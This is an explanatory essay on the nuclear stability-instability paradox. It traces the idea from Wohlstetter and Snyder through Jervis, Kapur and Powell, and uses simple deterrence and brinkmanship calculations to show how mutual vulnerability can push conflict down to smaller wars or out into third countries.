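# The stability-instability paradox: how mutual deterrence can move conflict to lower levels and to other people's countries

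## What is mutual deterrence, and what does the paradox say about it?

The stability-instability paradox is a claim about pairs of hostile states that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Neither state could survive an all-out nuclear war, so both are reluctant to start one. This mutual deterrence makes it less dangerous to start a smaller conflict, so raids, proxy wars and limited invasions become more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when strategists had the Soviet Union and Western Europe in mind. Later writers have applied it to India and Pakistan, to North Korea, to China and the United States, and to Russia's war in Ukraine.

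The stability and the instability belong to different levels of violence, so they don't contradict each other. Surprisingly, success in preventing the worst war may help cause lesser ones. Whether it does depends on exactly what the rivals can do to each other, and describing that requires some specialized terms.

### Deterrence and the power to strike back

To deter an opponent is to stop it from acting by threatening to make the action cost more than it is worth. Let G be what a challenger (the side that would use force to change the existing situation) hopes to gain. Let C be the damage that the defender (the side that wants to keep things as they are) threatens in return, and p the chance that the defender will really carry out the threat. Very roughly, the challenger has reason to hold back when

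p × C > G.

Nuclear weapons can make C enormous. They do nothing to guarantee p, and the paradox is in large part an argument about p.

A large arsenal does not even guarantee C, because the challenger may destroy it on the ground. Wohlstetter (1958) made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay from the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. He was answering a journalist who had supposed that the Soviet Union, even with ten thousand missiles, would be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would never take off. Even at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. He listed survival as only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to strike,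 reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A state has a first-strike capability if it can destroy so much of a rival's nuclear force that it could bear the remaining retaliation. It has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When both rivals have a second-strike capability, neither can escape destruction by attacking first, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. As Kurita points out in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, the term refers to the vulnerability of the two societies, whose weapons have to be safe.

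### What "stability" means

Wohlstetter asked his readers to imagine the opposite condition, in which each superpower could wipe out the other's forces by striking first. Like gunfighters in a Western, each would have to shoot first to survive. The situation in the 1950s was close to this. American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack, so the United States planned to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to attack. The Soviet Union had the same worry about its own forces and adopted a similar plan in the 1960s. Each side therefore had good reason to fear that the other would attack because it expected to be attacked.

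A state with secure second-strike forces has no reason to rush to use them. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability is the peacetime equivalent, in which neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that the opponent would gain by going first in a future crisis. Acton treats the two as the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons may fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, or spend years building more.

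Strategic stability is a state in which neither rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Counterintuitively, inaccurate missiles that are useful only against cities support this stability, while missile defenses undermine it because they might let their owner attack and survive the retaliation. American and Soviet arms negotiators used strategic stability as a standard from the middle of the Cold War, although Kurita notes that neither government ever fully accepted its own vulnerability.

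People also use the term "strategic stability" more loosely. Acton reports two wider senses, one of which is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states. In that sense the paradox would make no sense, since any border war between them would mean that strategic stability had already ended. The paradox needs the narrow sense, which covers only one cause of war, a hasty strike by a government that fears being struck first. Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse complained about this limit at the end of the Cold War. Arrangements that calm such fears need not restrain a state that attacks because it wants its neighbour's territory.

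### A Soviet attack on West Germany

Violence between nuclear rivals can be ranked by scale. The lowest levels are raids, probes along a disputed border, and proxy war, in which a state arms or directs somebody else's fighters. Next are limited and then full-scale wars between regular armies, then limited nuclear strikes, and finally all-out nuclear war. In the paradox, the top level is all-out nuclear war alone, and the lower levels include every smaller use of force, even a limited nuclear strike.

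The original worry was about West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons. Western planners assumed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had stronger armies than NATO, the American-led one. The United States therefore relied on extended deterrence, a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally as well as on itself. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced the doctrine of massive retaliation, under which a Soviet invasion risked American nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland.

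Suppose that Soviet tanks cross the border and the Soviet Union uses no nuclear weapons. As long as it has little means of reaching American cities, an American president can carry out the threat without bringing unbearable damage on the United States, so Moscow has to take p seriously. Once the Soviet Union has a second-strike capability, an American nuclear attack would destroy both countries. Without one, the armies on the ground would decide the war, and the Pact expects to win it. A Soviet leader who thinks that the president will hold back therefore has less to fear from invading than before. Although nobody's weapons have become worse, p has fallen because C has grown on both sides. Wohlstetter described the reverse case in 1958. He wrote that if America had a leakproof air defence, its threat of massive retaliation might be credible even against minor provocations, because carrying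 it out would expose America to no danger.

Charles de Gaulle raised the problem with John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle said that each superpower could now destroy the other, and that it was unclear whether the Americans would be the first to use nuclear weapons against a purely conventional attack. He expected them to do so only if they felt that their own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy answered that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were there so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on America. He also asked why the Germans should trust a French bomb to protect them if the French did not trust an American one, and de Gaulle replied that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

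The Warsaw Pact might still have been deterred from invading, because the inequality multiplies p by C, and when C is the destruction of one's country, a small p may be enough. Western strategists never agreed on this. Kurita, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, describes three camps. The first wanted the means to destroy enough Soviet weapons in advance for America to survive the retaliation. The second accepted mutual vulnerability but wanted a range of limited nuclear options, so that the president could order something less than a suicidal all-out attack. The third held that even a slight risk of all-out war, including one that nobody wanted, would deter the Pact from invading. The Pact never invaded, which fits the third camp's view but fits equally well with a Soviet Union that never meant to invade, and scholars still dispute whether it meant to.

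The remedies also weakened strategic stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that deterring an attack on America itself required rather little. But protecting Western Europe pushed Washington towards weapons and plans for striking Soviet forces early, and such plans undercut the mutual vulnerability on which that stability rests.

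### Down, or outward

In the West German case, the same two rivals refrain from all-out war but fight at a lower level. Snyder's argument concerns this downward shift. The paradox's name is often also used for another claim, that conflict moves outward into countries that belong to neither rival. Krepon writes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* that nuclear deterrents "channeled the superpower competition into 'safer' pursuits", and he counts proxy wars among these. A paper from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) sums up the paradox as global peace and local war.

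The reasoning about West Germany explains why a threat of nuclear retaliation loses force, but not why anyone would want to fight in Angola. The claim that mutual deterrence can move conflict to other people's countries needs at least two more premises.

- **No retaliation at the top level.** Harm done in the distant place must not bring nuclear war on the state that does it. Places and peoples of this kind, outside the rivals' own territory and firm guarantees, make up the periphery.
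- **A reason to be there.** The rivals must want something on the periphery, if only to keep the other side from having it. Two rivals who cared nothing for distant countries could deter each other and leave everyone else in peace.

West Germany lay outside the periphery because the United States had promised to defend it and had put troops there. This guarantee was only partly reassuring. De Gaulle told Kennedy that if the superpowers used only tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for battlefield use, Western and Central Europe would be devastated while Russia and America were left unharmed. Some countries fall between treaty allies and countries with no ties to the defending power. Kurita suggests that a challenger with the weaker army may prefer to attack a marginal partner of its rival, since the risk of escalation there can be as low as in a proxy war.

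Even with both premises granted, third parties might suffer for quite different reasons, and it matters which one a writer has in mind.

The permission claim is that deterrence makes limited or distant war less risky, so rivals wage more of it. A government that arms rebels in its rival's client state need not expect a missile attack in response. The claim covers shifts both to lower levels of conflict and to other countries, and Snyder's argument makes it about the first. The natural test is whether rivals fight more small wars after they become mutually vulnerable than before.

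The substitution claim is that rivals fight elsewhere because they cannot fight each other directly. Krepon's word "channeled" suggests this, since it implies that the hostility would otherwise have gone somewhere else. The claim assumes that the hostility will find an outlet, and that without deterrence the rivals would have fought each other directly. A proxy war alone is poor evidence for it, because a state may have wanted that war anyway, for local reasons. One would have to show that the rivals were heading for a direct war and that the distant war took its place.

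In compensation, rivals avoid fighting each other, even by proxy, by dividing what belongs to a third party. For example, two powers that want the same country each take half of it, and anyone counting clashes between them would find none.

### The idea before Snyder

Much of this was in print in the 1950s. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart observed that, to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, "it increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon takes the sentence from a 1960 reprint, the book *Deterrent or Defence*. Kennedy (1960), who reviewed the book while still a senator, supports the 1954 date by noting that it combines essays from 1952, 1954 and 1956. Liddell Hart was already making the paradox's causal claim, that making one kind of war less likely makes another more likely. He does not say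 here whether the victims of "local aggression" would be the rivals' close allies or countries on the periphery.

In a 1956 book, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett took up the common opinion that strategic air power had abolished global war, and asked about the budget it needed: "how little effort must be put into it to keep global war abolished". The Spectator (1956), reviewing the book that November, reported that for Blackett the major military problems were now the small colonial wars in progress around the world. Saying that these wars are the problem left over after a nuclear stalemate is a weaker claim than saying that the stalemate causes them.

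Blackett's question is remembered largely because Wohlstetter quoted it two years later as an example of complacency. Blackett had thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile, but by 1958 it was common knowledge that one would. Wohlstetter concluded that preventing general war would take continuous effort, and that even success would not be "adequate for crises on the periphery".

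The closest argument to Snyder's is in Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Kissinger argued that an all-out strategy might well deter all-out war, but that as the only answer to aggression it could invite limited attacks, none of which would seem worth an all-out war. The defender would have to choose between suicide and a series of small losses, and the advantage would lie with whichever side could leave the other to decide whether to start an all-out war. He wanted the United States to be able to fight limited wars, partly to hold the peripheral areas of Eurasia. But he was describing a future stalemate, since in 1957 he still thought that the United States could, for a limited time, probably impose its will on the Soviet Union by surprise attack.

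None of these writers used the phrase "stability-instability paradox". Krepon traced the idea's history in Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), but he was not sure who had coined the phrase and asked readers to tell him if they knew.

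## What did Glenn Snyder argue in 1965?

Snyder did not use the phrase either. He made the argument in two pages of an eighteen-page essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", published in Paul Seabury's collection *The Balance of Power* (1965). Later papers cite the same essay under different dates. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, calls it Snyder's 1961 essay, although 1961 is the year of Snyder's book *Deterrence and Defense*. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, cite a 1969 reprint from a volume whose editors included a different Snyder.

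The essay's broader subject was whether nuclear weapons had ended the balance of power. Snyder thought they had not, and the paradox arose from his answer.

### Two balances at once

The balance of power is the old idea that states keep one another in check by arming and forming alliances against whichever state threatens to dominate them. In the 1950s some scholars thought that nuclear deterrence had replaced this process with something quite different. Burns (1957), for example, argued that a new weapon could push the great powers into new strategies, and that they would then have to reassess their national interests and the value of alliances and conventional arms. According to *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958), the term "balance of terror" had gradually replaced "balance of power". People used to compare the resources that each coalition could mobilize for a long war, but this seemed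 pointless once a few hydrogen bombs could paralyse a medium-sized country.

Snyder replied that the new technology "has not terminated but only modified the balance of power process". He argued that a second equilibrium, the balance of terror, now lay on top of the older one. The two followed different principles and scholars could analyse them separately, but in practice they were mixed together. Snyder had already written about the problem in a 1960 article for *A New Balance of Power?*, an issue of the Journal of International Affairs to which Burns also contributed.

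Snyder's 1959 distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment helps to explain how the principles differ. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describes it as follows. Denial means convincing an enemy that an attack would fail because the defence is strong. Punishment means threatening to make the enemy suffer for attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. Armies deter mostly by denial and strategic nuclear weapons mostly by punishment, though Snyder warned that nobody could draw the line sharply. A threat to defend oneself is easy to believe, and the enemy can estimate the losses fairly well. A threat of nuclear punishment involves far greater damage, which is hard to estimate, and is less believable because the punisher can expect to be punished in turn.

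Equality between the two sides therefore matters much more in the balance of power than in the balance of terror. If one side doubles its tanks, the other is worse off until it finds more tanks or another ally. Doubling its missiles need not change much, as long as the other side could still destroy the attacker's cities after being attacked.

### The two key sentences

"The greater the stability" of the balance of terror, Snyder wrote, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence". He argued that once two rivals understand that neither could disarm the other by striking first, each becomes "less inhibited" than it would be under an unstable nuclear balance. Either may then start a conventional war more readily, or even use a few nuclear weapons in a limited way. Kurita reads the essay as describing a worry already common among Western strategists.

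Snyder compared a stable nuclear balance with an unstable one, not nuclear states with non-nuclear states, a distinction that people who cite the passage often overlook. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, call this the standard version of the paradox and separate it from related claims about what happens when states first acquire the bomb or enlarge their arsenals. The choice of comparison can reverse the prediction. Two rivals with a few exposed missiles each are both nuclear powers, but their balance is unstable, so on Snyder's reasoning they should be more careful about small wars than rivals with well-hidden arsenals.

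An unstable nuclear balance can make states more careful about starting a conventional war. Suppose that state A could destroy nearly all of state B's missiles by firing first. During a conventional war, A would be tempted to do so. B would expect this and want to fire before it lost its weapons, and A would expect that in turn. If both governments foresee this, neither will start the conventional war. Kroenig and Trager obtain this result in a formal model. Secure second-strike forces remove the temptation to fire first, which also removes a reason to avoid conventional war.

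Snyder's argument also requires both sides to know where they stand. An undetectable submarine fleet does little to reassure an enemy who believes it can be found. "Less inhibited" refers only to restraint, so a government with no wish to attack its neighbour will not do so even if attacking has become safe.

Snyder included limited nuclear strikes among the things that a stable balance makes easier. On his account, only all-out nuclear war becomes less likely, so his argument doesn't quite fit the common summary that nuclear weapons bring peace at the nuclear level and war below it.

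Snyder's paradox connects only the balance of terror and the balance of power. Kurita notes that Snyder's 1960 article put interference in the internal politics of Third World countries under a third heading, the "balance of persuasion". Sending an army into a third country would presumably still belong to the balance of power, but funding one faction in another country's civil conflict might not. Snyder is therefore a weak authority for the claim that mutual deterrence drove the superpowers into other people's countries. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

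### How a small war can upset the nuclear balance

Snyder also argued that smaller conflicts could affect the nuclear balance, a point most summaries leave out. Johnson quotes Snyder's list of events that could disturb the balance: an exchange of threats and counterthreats, a limited conventional war that one side is in danger of losing, a limited nuclear strike, an escalating nuclear war, "and many others". Snyder wrote that any of these "may drastically increase the potential cost and risk of not striking first".

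In peacetime, each government can wait because it expects the other to wait. But if one government's army starts to collapse during a war, that government may suspect that the enemy now expects a desperate nuclear strike and is preparing to forestall it. Waiting becomes more frightening, even though neither side has built or lost a missile. A balance can therefore be stable in peacetime and unstable in the middle of a war. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at RAND, reached a similar view in the same years. He wrote in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that if general war came at all, it would come through the escalation of lesser, regional conflicts.

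Snyder argued that security at the nuclear level encourages small wars, but also that a small war that goes badly can destroy that security.

Snyder reportedly also raised the opposite possibility, that a stable nuclear balance could make lower levels of conflict more stable too. When neither side can win by a sudden all-out strike, a war would probably escalate in steps, and fear of being drawn up those steps could deter even a modest attack. This would fit what Snyder had written about battlefield nuclear weapons a few years before. In passages that Yamashita quotes, he warned that a tactical nuclear war was much more likely than a conventional one to produce accidents leading to full-scale war. Even without an accident, it could "easily shade into a 'spiraling' situation", with each side increasing the violence slightly to persuade the other to settle.

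The paradox largely disappears if leaders fear this spiral as much as a surprise attack, but it remains if they trust themselves to stop in time. Snyder's logic alone cannot show which is true.

### The NATO problem

The practical question behind the essay was how to defend Western Europe once the threat of massive retaliation had become hard to believe. After 1955 the Soviet Union deployed bombers that could reach America, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December the NATO governments agreed to host American nuclear warheads and intermediate-range missiles. By the 1960s the United States had about 7,000 warheads in Europe.

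These weapons could serve two opposite purposes, so they did not settle the matter. They could tie a war in Germany to the American strategic arsenal, so that Moscow could not fight there without risking a strategic nuclear attack. Or they could substitute for that arsenal, letting the superpowers fight a nuclear war in Europe while sparing themselves. Snyder called the corresponding European fears abandonment, in which America would not use its strategic weapons for Europe's sake, and entrapment, in which somebody would use nuclear weapons in a way that made Europe the main battlefield.

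Snyder's work on deterrence examined how local forces affect the credibility of a nuclear threat. American soldiers near the border could act as a tripwire, since an attack that killed them would make American retaliation more likely. An army strong enough to prevent a quick conquest would also help, because a president is unlikely to start a nuclear war over land that is already lost. But a very large army might suggest that the United States hoped never to use its strategic weapons. In Yamashita's account of this reasoning, adding troops made the nuclear threat more credible up to about forty NATO divisions and less credible beyond that. A long conventional war would also weaken the threat, since it would give leaders time to reconsider.

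The NATO allies were divided over a very similar issue. In February 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a strategy of flexible response, under which NATO would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces and escalate only as far as it needed to. The Americans feared that under massive retaliation any clash in Europe might turn directly into all-out nuclear war. West Germany cared more about avoiding a war than winning one, and its leaders worried that a promise to start with conventional weapons would let Moscow calculate the risks of an attack in advance.

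NATO adopted flexible response only in December 1967, so Snyder's essay appeared while the allies were still arguing over it. Yamashita describes the result as a compromise that solved neither side's problem. The allies would answer a nuclear attack at once, but after a conventional attack they would consult for as long as time allowed. They also had to decide where the first NATO nuclear weapons would fall. West Germany favoured targets deep inside the Soviet Union, while the Americans wanted to keep to the battle area, which would often have meant West Germany. They settled on targets in Eastern Europe, sparing their own territory at the expense of people who had no part in the decision.

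It is harder to say whether Snyder's condition had been met by 1965. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, places American nuclear superiority in 1962–67 and the start of mutual deterrence in 1968. If those dates are right, Snyder was writing about the near future. But de Gaulle told Kennedy in 1961 that each superpower could already destroy the other. Snyder's argument depends on what both sides believed, so impressions like de Gaulle's may matter more than later estimates of missile numbers. They also make it hard to name the year when the paradox should have taken effect, which any before-and-after test requires.

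### Three Western answers

Glaser's three camps, which he called schools, disagreed about which part of the problem to attack.

The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability by combining early strikes on Soviet nuclear forces with defences against whatever survived. In Snyder's terms, it was trying to regain something like a first-strike capability. This would deal with the paradox directly, but by making the nuclear balance less stable. Kroenig and Trager note that American strategists avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke instead of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one.

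The military denial school accepted mutual vulnerability and wanted enough limited nuclear options for NATO to fight and win a limited nuclear war. For this to work, the Soviet Union would have had to respect the same limits. The available equipment also fell far short of what the plans required. Colby writes in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* that American forces at the end of the Cold War were still designed above all to deliver one massive blow, and that the means of controlling escalation existed only "unevenly and imperfectly".

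The punitive retaliation school thought that no special measures were necessary, since a slight risk of all-out war was deterrent enough. A formula that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George shows how slight that risk could be. Let B be the benefit of a successful attack, C and R the costs and damage that the attacker would suffer from retaliation, and p the probability of retaliation. Deterrence is likely to hold when

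p(C + R) > (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p > B / (B + C + R).

If the attacker would lose 99 times as much as it hoped to gain, any chance of retaliation above one in a hundred is enough to deter it. The formula's weak point is psychological, because it works only if leaders take a one per cent chance of ruin as seriously as the arithmetic requires and do not persuade themselves that a careful attack would reduce that chance to zero.

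No side clearly won the debate. The punitive retaliation view supported arms control, while the other two schools influenced successive Western nuclear plans. Soviet leaders saw the resulting American weapons as preparation for a first strike and sought better counterforce weapons and defences of their own. Belief in the paradox thus helped drive the arms race through fear of a Soviet invasion, even though the invasion never came.

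### Jervis's objection

The American political scientist Robert Jervis stated the paradox in 1984, in one of its clearest versions. He wrote that each side was relatively free to provoke the other at lower levels because the balance was so stable at the level of all-out war, and that the Soviet second-strike capability would "deter our deterrent". He accepted the logic but doubted that it described the real world because, as Bailo and Goldsmith summarize his reasoning, a challenger could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

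A government might order a limited attack and intend to keep it limited, but what happens next depends on the other side's reply, on commanders with poor information, and on decisions that neither government has foreseen. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Jervis wrote of costs arriving through "a chain of actions that cannot be entirely foreseen or controlled". Misperception makes this worse because leaders in a crisis tend to see their own troop movements as reasonable and the enemy's as threatening, so each side may believe it is showing restraint while both escalate.

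Better means of control might not help much either. Jervis compared the situation to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to be as frightening as before.

Snyder and Jervis agreed that a small war could grow, and Snyder's list of provocations depends on that possibility. The remaining dispute is over whether governments feel the danger before they act. If Soviet leaders had been confident of keeping a war in Germany limited, they would have been less inhibited about starting one, even if their confidence was foolish. But the nuclear balance would have restrained them at the lower levels as well if they shared Jervis's doubts. Jervis's objection is probably strongest for large attacks, because it is much easier to imagine an invasion by dozens of divisions running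 out of control than a raid by fifty men. He could therefore be right about West Germany but wrong about some border skirmishes.

### The invasion that never came

The Warsaw Pact did not invade Western Europe, before or after the superpowers became mutually vulnerable. Many Americans concluded that their strategic arsenal still deterred a conventional attack despite the danger to their own cities. If they were right, this supports Jervis and the punitive retaliation school. But NATO's troops and tactical weapons may also have helped deter an attack, in which case the paradox was a real danger that the allies contained.

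Or there may have been little Soviet aggression to deter. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers. Kurita adds that mutual vulnerability can free an attacker only if nuclear threats had been holding it back. If Moscow did not intend to invade when America could have bombed it with little fear of retaliation, America's loss of that advantage gave Moscow no new reason to invade.

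Kurita also suggests that the danger Snyder described may limit itself. A stronger attacking army is more likely to win a conventional war, but it also brings the defender closer to total defeat. A government facing total defeat has much less to lose by using nuclear weapons, so its threat to use them becomes more credible again. Mutual vulnerability might therefore not have made it safe for the Soviet Union to launch an offensive powerful enough to reach the Rhine.

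## Why would safety from nuclear war make smaller wars more likely?

Snyder argued that nuclear weapons stop deterring a small war once nobody expects it to turn nuclear. Many people who now use the phrase "stability-instability paradox" mean nearly the opposite. They think a small war is attractive because the fear that it might turn nuclear keeps the other side from hitting back.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, found two opposing explanations in the scholarship on South Asia. Almost every author blamed the paradox for the continuing violence, but few explained how it worked. Šumit Ganguly and Lowell Dittmer attributed the fighting to fear of nuclear escalation, while Kenneth Waltz attributed it to the absence of that danger, writing that "the impossibility of fighting at high levels" made fighting at low levels possible. Scott Sagan likewise wrote that a stable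 nuclear balance lets states take offensive action "with impunity".

### Two mechanisms

In the red-line model, small wars are attractive because both sides trust that they will stay small. Each government recognizes some limit, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, and expects the other to respect it. Below that limit, the rivals fight much as they would if neither had nuclear weapons, so the side with the stronger army has the advantage. This is Snyder's mechanism, and according to Kapur, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev openly used the same reasoning to threaten the United States over Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

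In the brinkmanship model, small wars are attractive to a challenger because the danger of escalation stops the other side from hitting back hard. A defender with the better army could throw the challenger out, but that would require a bigger war, which might end in a nuclear exchange, so the defender accepts the loss or responds weakly. The side willing to run more risk wins, even if its army is weaker.

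If fighting becomes more likely to turn nuclear, the red-line model predicts fewer small wars, while the brinkmanship model predicts more. The danger helps the defender in the first model and the challenger in the second. NATO's tripwire in Germany, for example, was meant to worry the challenger. A challenger practising brinkmanship wants to worry the defender, so it has reason to make its own arsenal look a little unsafe.

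### One change, two results

Suppose that a nuclear war would do each side 10,000 units of harm, and that a border dispute is worth a few dozen units to each. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.

A strong challenger is considering a limited war that would be worth +40 to it, after counting the ordinary costs of fighting. If r is the risk that the war turns nuclear, the war is worth roughly

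40 − 10,000r,

which is positive only if r is below 0.4%. At a risk of 1% the war is worth −60, and the challenger stays at home. At 0.1% it is worth +30, and the challenger invades.

Now suppose a weak challenger wants to seize a strip of land. The seizure is worth +30 to the challenger if the defender lets it stand and −50 if the defender counterattacks with its better army. Without the risk of nuclear war, counterattacking would be worth 50 more to the defender than accepting the loss. The seizure is too small to turn nuclear by itself, but the counterattack might.

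At a 1% risk of nuclear war, the counterattack is worth 50 − 100 = −50 to the defender, so the defender holds back. The challenger foresees this and takes the land. At a 0.1% risk, the counterattack is worth 50 − 10 = +40, so the defender would counterattack. The challenger would lose 50 in the fighting and another 10 in nuclear risk, so it leaves the land alone.

The same drop in nuclear risk, from 1% to 0.1%, leads a strong challenger to start a war but keeps a weak one from doing so. Predicting whether a safer nuclear balance will bring more small wars therefore requires knowing which side wants to change things and which side has the stronger army.

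The strong challenger worries about the war it would start, while the weak challenger benefits from the danger of the defender's reply. If seizing the land itself had some chance s of causing a nuclear war, it would be worth 30 − 10,000s to the weak challenger even if the defender did nothing, so s would have to be below 0.3% for the seizure to be worthwhile. But the risk in the counterattack has to be above 0.5%, or the defender will strike. The weak challenger therefore needs small fights to be fairly safe, as they are below a clear red line, and large ones to be dangerous, as they are in brinkmanship.

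All these thresholds are below one per cent. No government can measure the chance of nuclear war that precisely, so the decision depends on what leaders believe the chance is, and two well-informed advisers could reasonably disagree about whether it is above or below the threshold.

### Kapur's reversal of Snyder

Kapur's case against applying Snyder to South Asia follows the same logic as the weak challenger's calculation. Kapur argued that the dissatisfied side in South Asia has the weaker army, whereas NATO believed that the dissatisfied side in Cold War Europe had the stronger one. Pakistan wants more of Kashmir, while India would accept the line that now divides the territory. If both countries were confident that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any incursion with a full-scale attack, and Pakistan would be foolish to provoke one. Pakistan can therefore risk aggression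 only if a full-scale war might turn nuclear.

Kapur distinguishes limited conventional conflict from full-scale conventional war. Limited conflict includes fighting by guerrillas and proxies, and by regular troops as long as they do not cross an official border on a scale that threatens catastrophic defeat. Kapur thinks such fighting is unlikely to turn nuclear at once, and that the danger is of it growing into a full-scale war. Instability encourages a weak challenger only "up to a point", because if every skirmish were likely to bring a nuclear strike, skirmishing would be too dangerous for anyone.

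A weak challenger must still be able to win something before the defender can use its full strength. In 2005 Kapur judged that Pakistan could do this, because the two armies were roughly equal near the border and Pakistan might have had the advantage for the first few weeks. After about six weeks India would have had around 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21, and over several months it could have won decisively. Kapur also sees a diplomatic motive for Pakistan, since nuclear danger attracts foreign mediators, who might obtain better terms than Pakistan could get alone. Whether this explains Pakistan's behaviour, including the 1999 Kargil war, is a separate, historical question.

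Part of the disagreement with Snyder comes from the word "stability". Kapur uses "strategic stability" to mean that decision-makers think a conventional war is unlikely to go nuclear. Two states can be unstable in this sense even if they are stable in the narrower sense, which concerns first strikes and arms races. Suppose both have well-hidden missiles, so neither gains by striking first, but one would rather use a nuclear weapon than be conquered. Invading that country would be very dangerous even though its nuclear balance with its neighbour is secure.

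Kurita builds on this possibility. Mutual vulnerability normally makes a nuclear threat hard to believe, so a challenger that wants to use one for protection has to make the danger credible. Weakness helps, because a state facing total defeat has little left to lose. Kurita adds that weakness isn't strictly necessary, since any large war between nuclear powers might escalate.

The protection has limits. Kurita argues that a weak challenger will struggle to deter a reply in proportion to its own attack, because it does not want a nuclear war either. A raid may bring a raid in return, and a series of raids could lead to the conventional war the weaker side most wants to avoid. Its safest choices are therefore local probes, paramilitary forces and proxies. Kurita counts Pakistan, North Korea and Russia as weak challengers and says that, of the current rivalries to which people apply the paradox,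 only the one between the United States and China has no clearly weaker side. If so, most people who invoke Snyder today are describing situations that fit Kapur's argument better.

### How can anyone threaten a war that nobody would choose?

In the worked example, the defender fears a 1% chance of nuclear war. But if both sides have a second-strike capability, starting such a war would be suicidal for either side, so it is not obvious where the 1% comes from. A weak state facing conquest might start one anyway, but most disputes don't threaten a state's survival.

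Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" as a way around the credibility problem. A government cannot credibly threaten to destroy itself on purpose, but it can credibly enter a crisis or a limited war that might get out of hand, and stay in it as the danger grows. Radar may give a false warning, for example, or a local commander may exceed orders. Each side raises or tolerates this shared risk in the hope that the other will find it unbearable first.

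Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of nuclear attack that it will accept in order to prevail. Suppose that prevailing is worth v, that backing down costs q, and that nuclear war costs N. The state should hold on at risk r if

(1 − r)v − rN > −q,

so its resolve is

R = (v + q) / (v + N).

Resolve rises with the value of winning and with how bad giving in would be, and it falls as nuclear war gets worse. In the example above, v is 50 for the defender, q is zero and N is 10,000, which gives a resolve of about 0.5%, so the defender will counterattack at a risk of 0.1% but not at 1%. If nuclear war would be equally bad for both sides, the one that cares more about the dispute has more resolve. Unlike in the red-line model, the two arsenals therefore don't simply cancel out.

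If both sides know which has more resolve, the less resolute state gives way before running any risk, because it knows the other can always go further. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute and expects the other to back down.

The theory of brinkmanship assumes that leaders hate the risk of nuclear war but sometimes hate backing down even more. Powell thinks people often mistake brinkmanship for a taste for danger. The political scientist Richard Betts described the strategy as "risk-maximizing", and some critics have treated the caution of real leaders as evidence against the theory. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials believed that nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it, accepted some of that risk, and deliberately used it to affect what the Soviet Union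 could do.

### Powell: more force, more risk

*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds military power to standard accounts of brinkmanship, in which the outcome depends on resolve and hardly at all on the size of the armies. In the model, a challenger decides how much of its military power to use. Using more makes the challenger more likely to win if the war stays limited, but also makes a nuclear exchange more likely. The defender then decides whether to resist in ways that raise the risk further.

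A simple calculation, much cruder than Powell's model, shows how the trade-off works. A challenger wants a prize worth 100, and nuclear war would cost it 10,000. Let f be the share of its army that it commits, and suppose that its chance of winning is also f. Let the nuclear risk be k × f², so that each extra division adds more danger than the last. The attack is then worth about

100f − 10,000kf².

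The challenger does best by committing its whole army if k is 0.5%, but only a quarter of it if k is 2%. The sharper trade-off between power and risk makes the attack smaller, and it also reduces the total risk the challenger runs from 0.5% to 0.125%.

Powell calls the strategic balance less stable when the trade-off is sharper. In the 2015 paper, he concludes that less stability makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at lower levels. He presents this as a formal version of the paradox, although Snyder had argued that greater stability makes violence at the lower levels more likely. In both theories, instability deters full-scale conventional war, which Snyder counted among the lower levels. The two disagree about limited uses of force, where Powell's result is closer to Kapur's.

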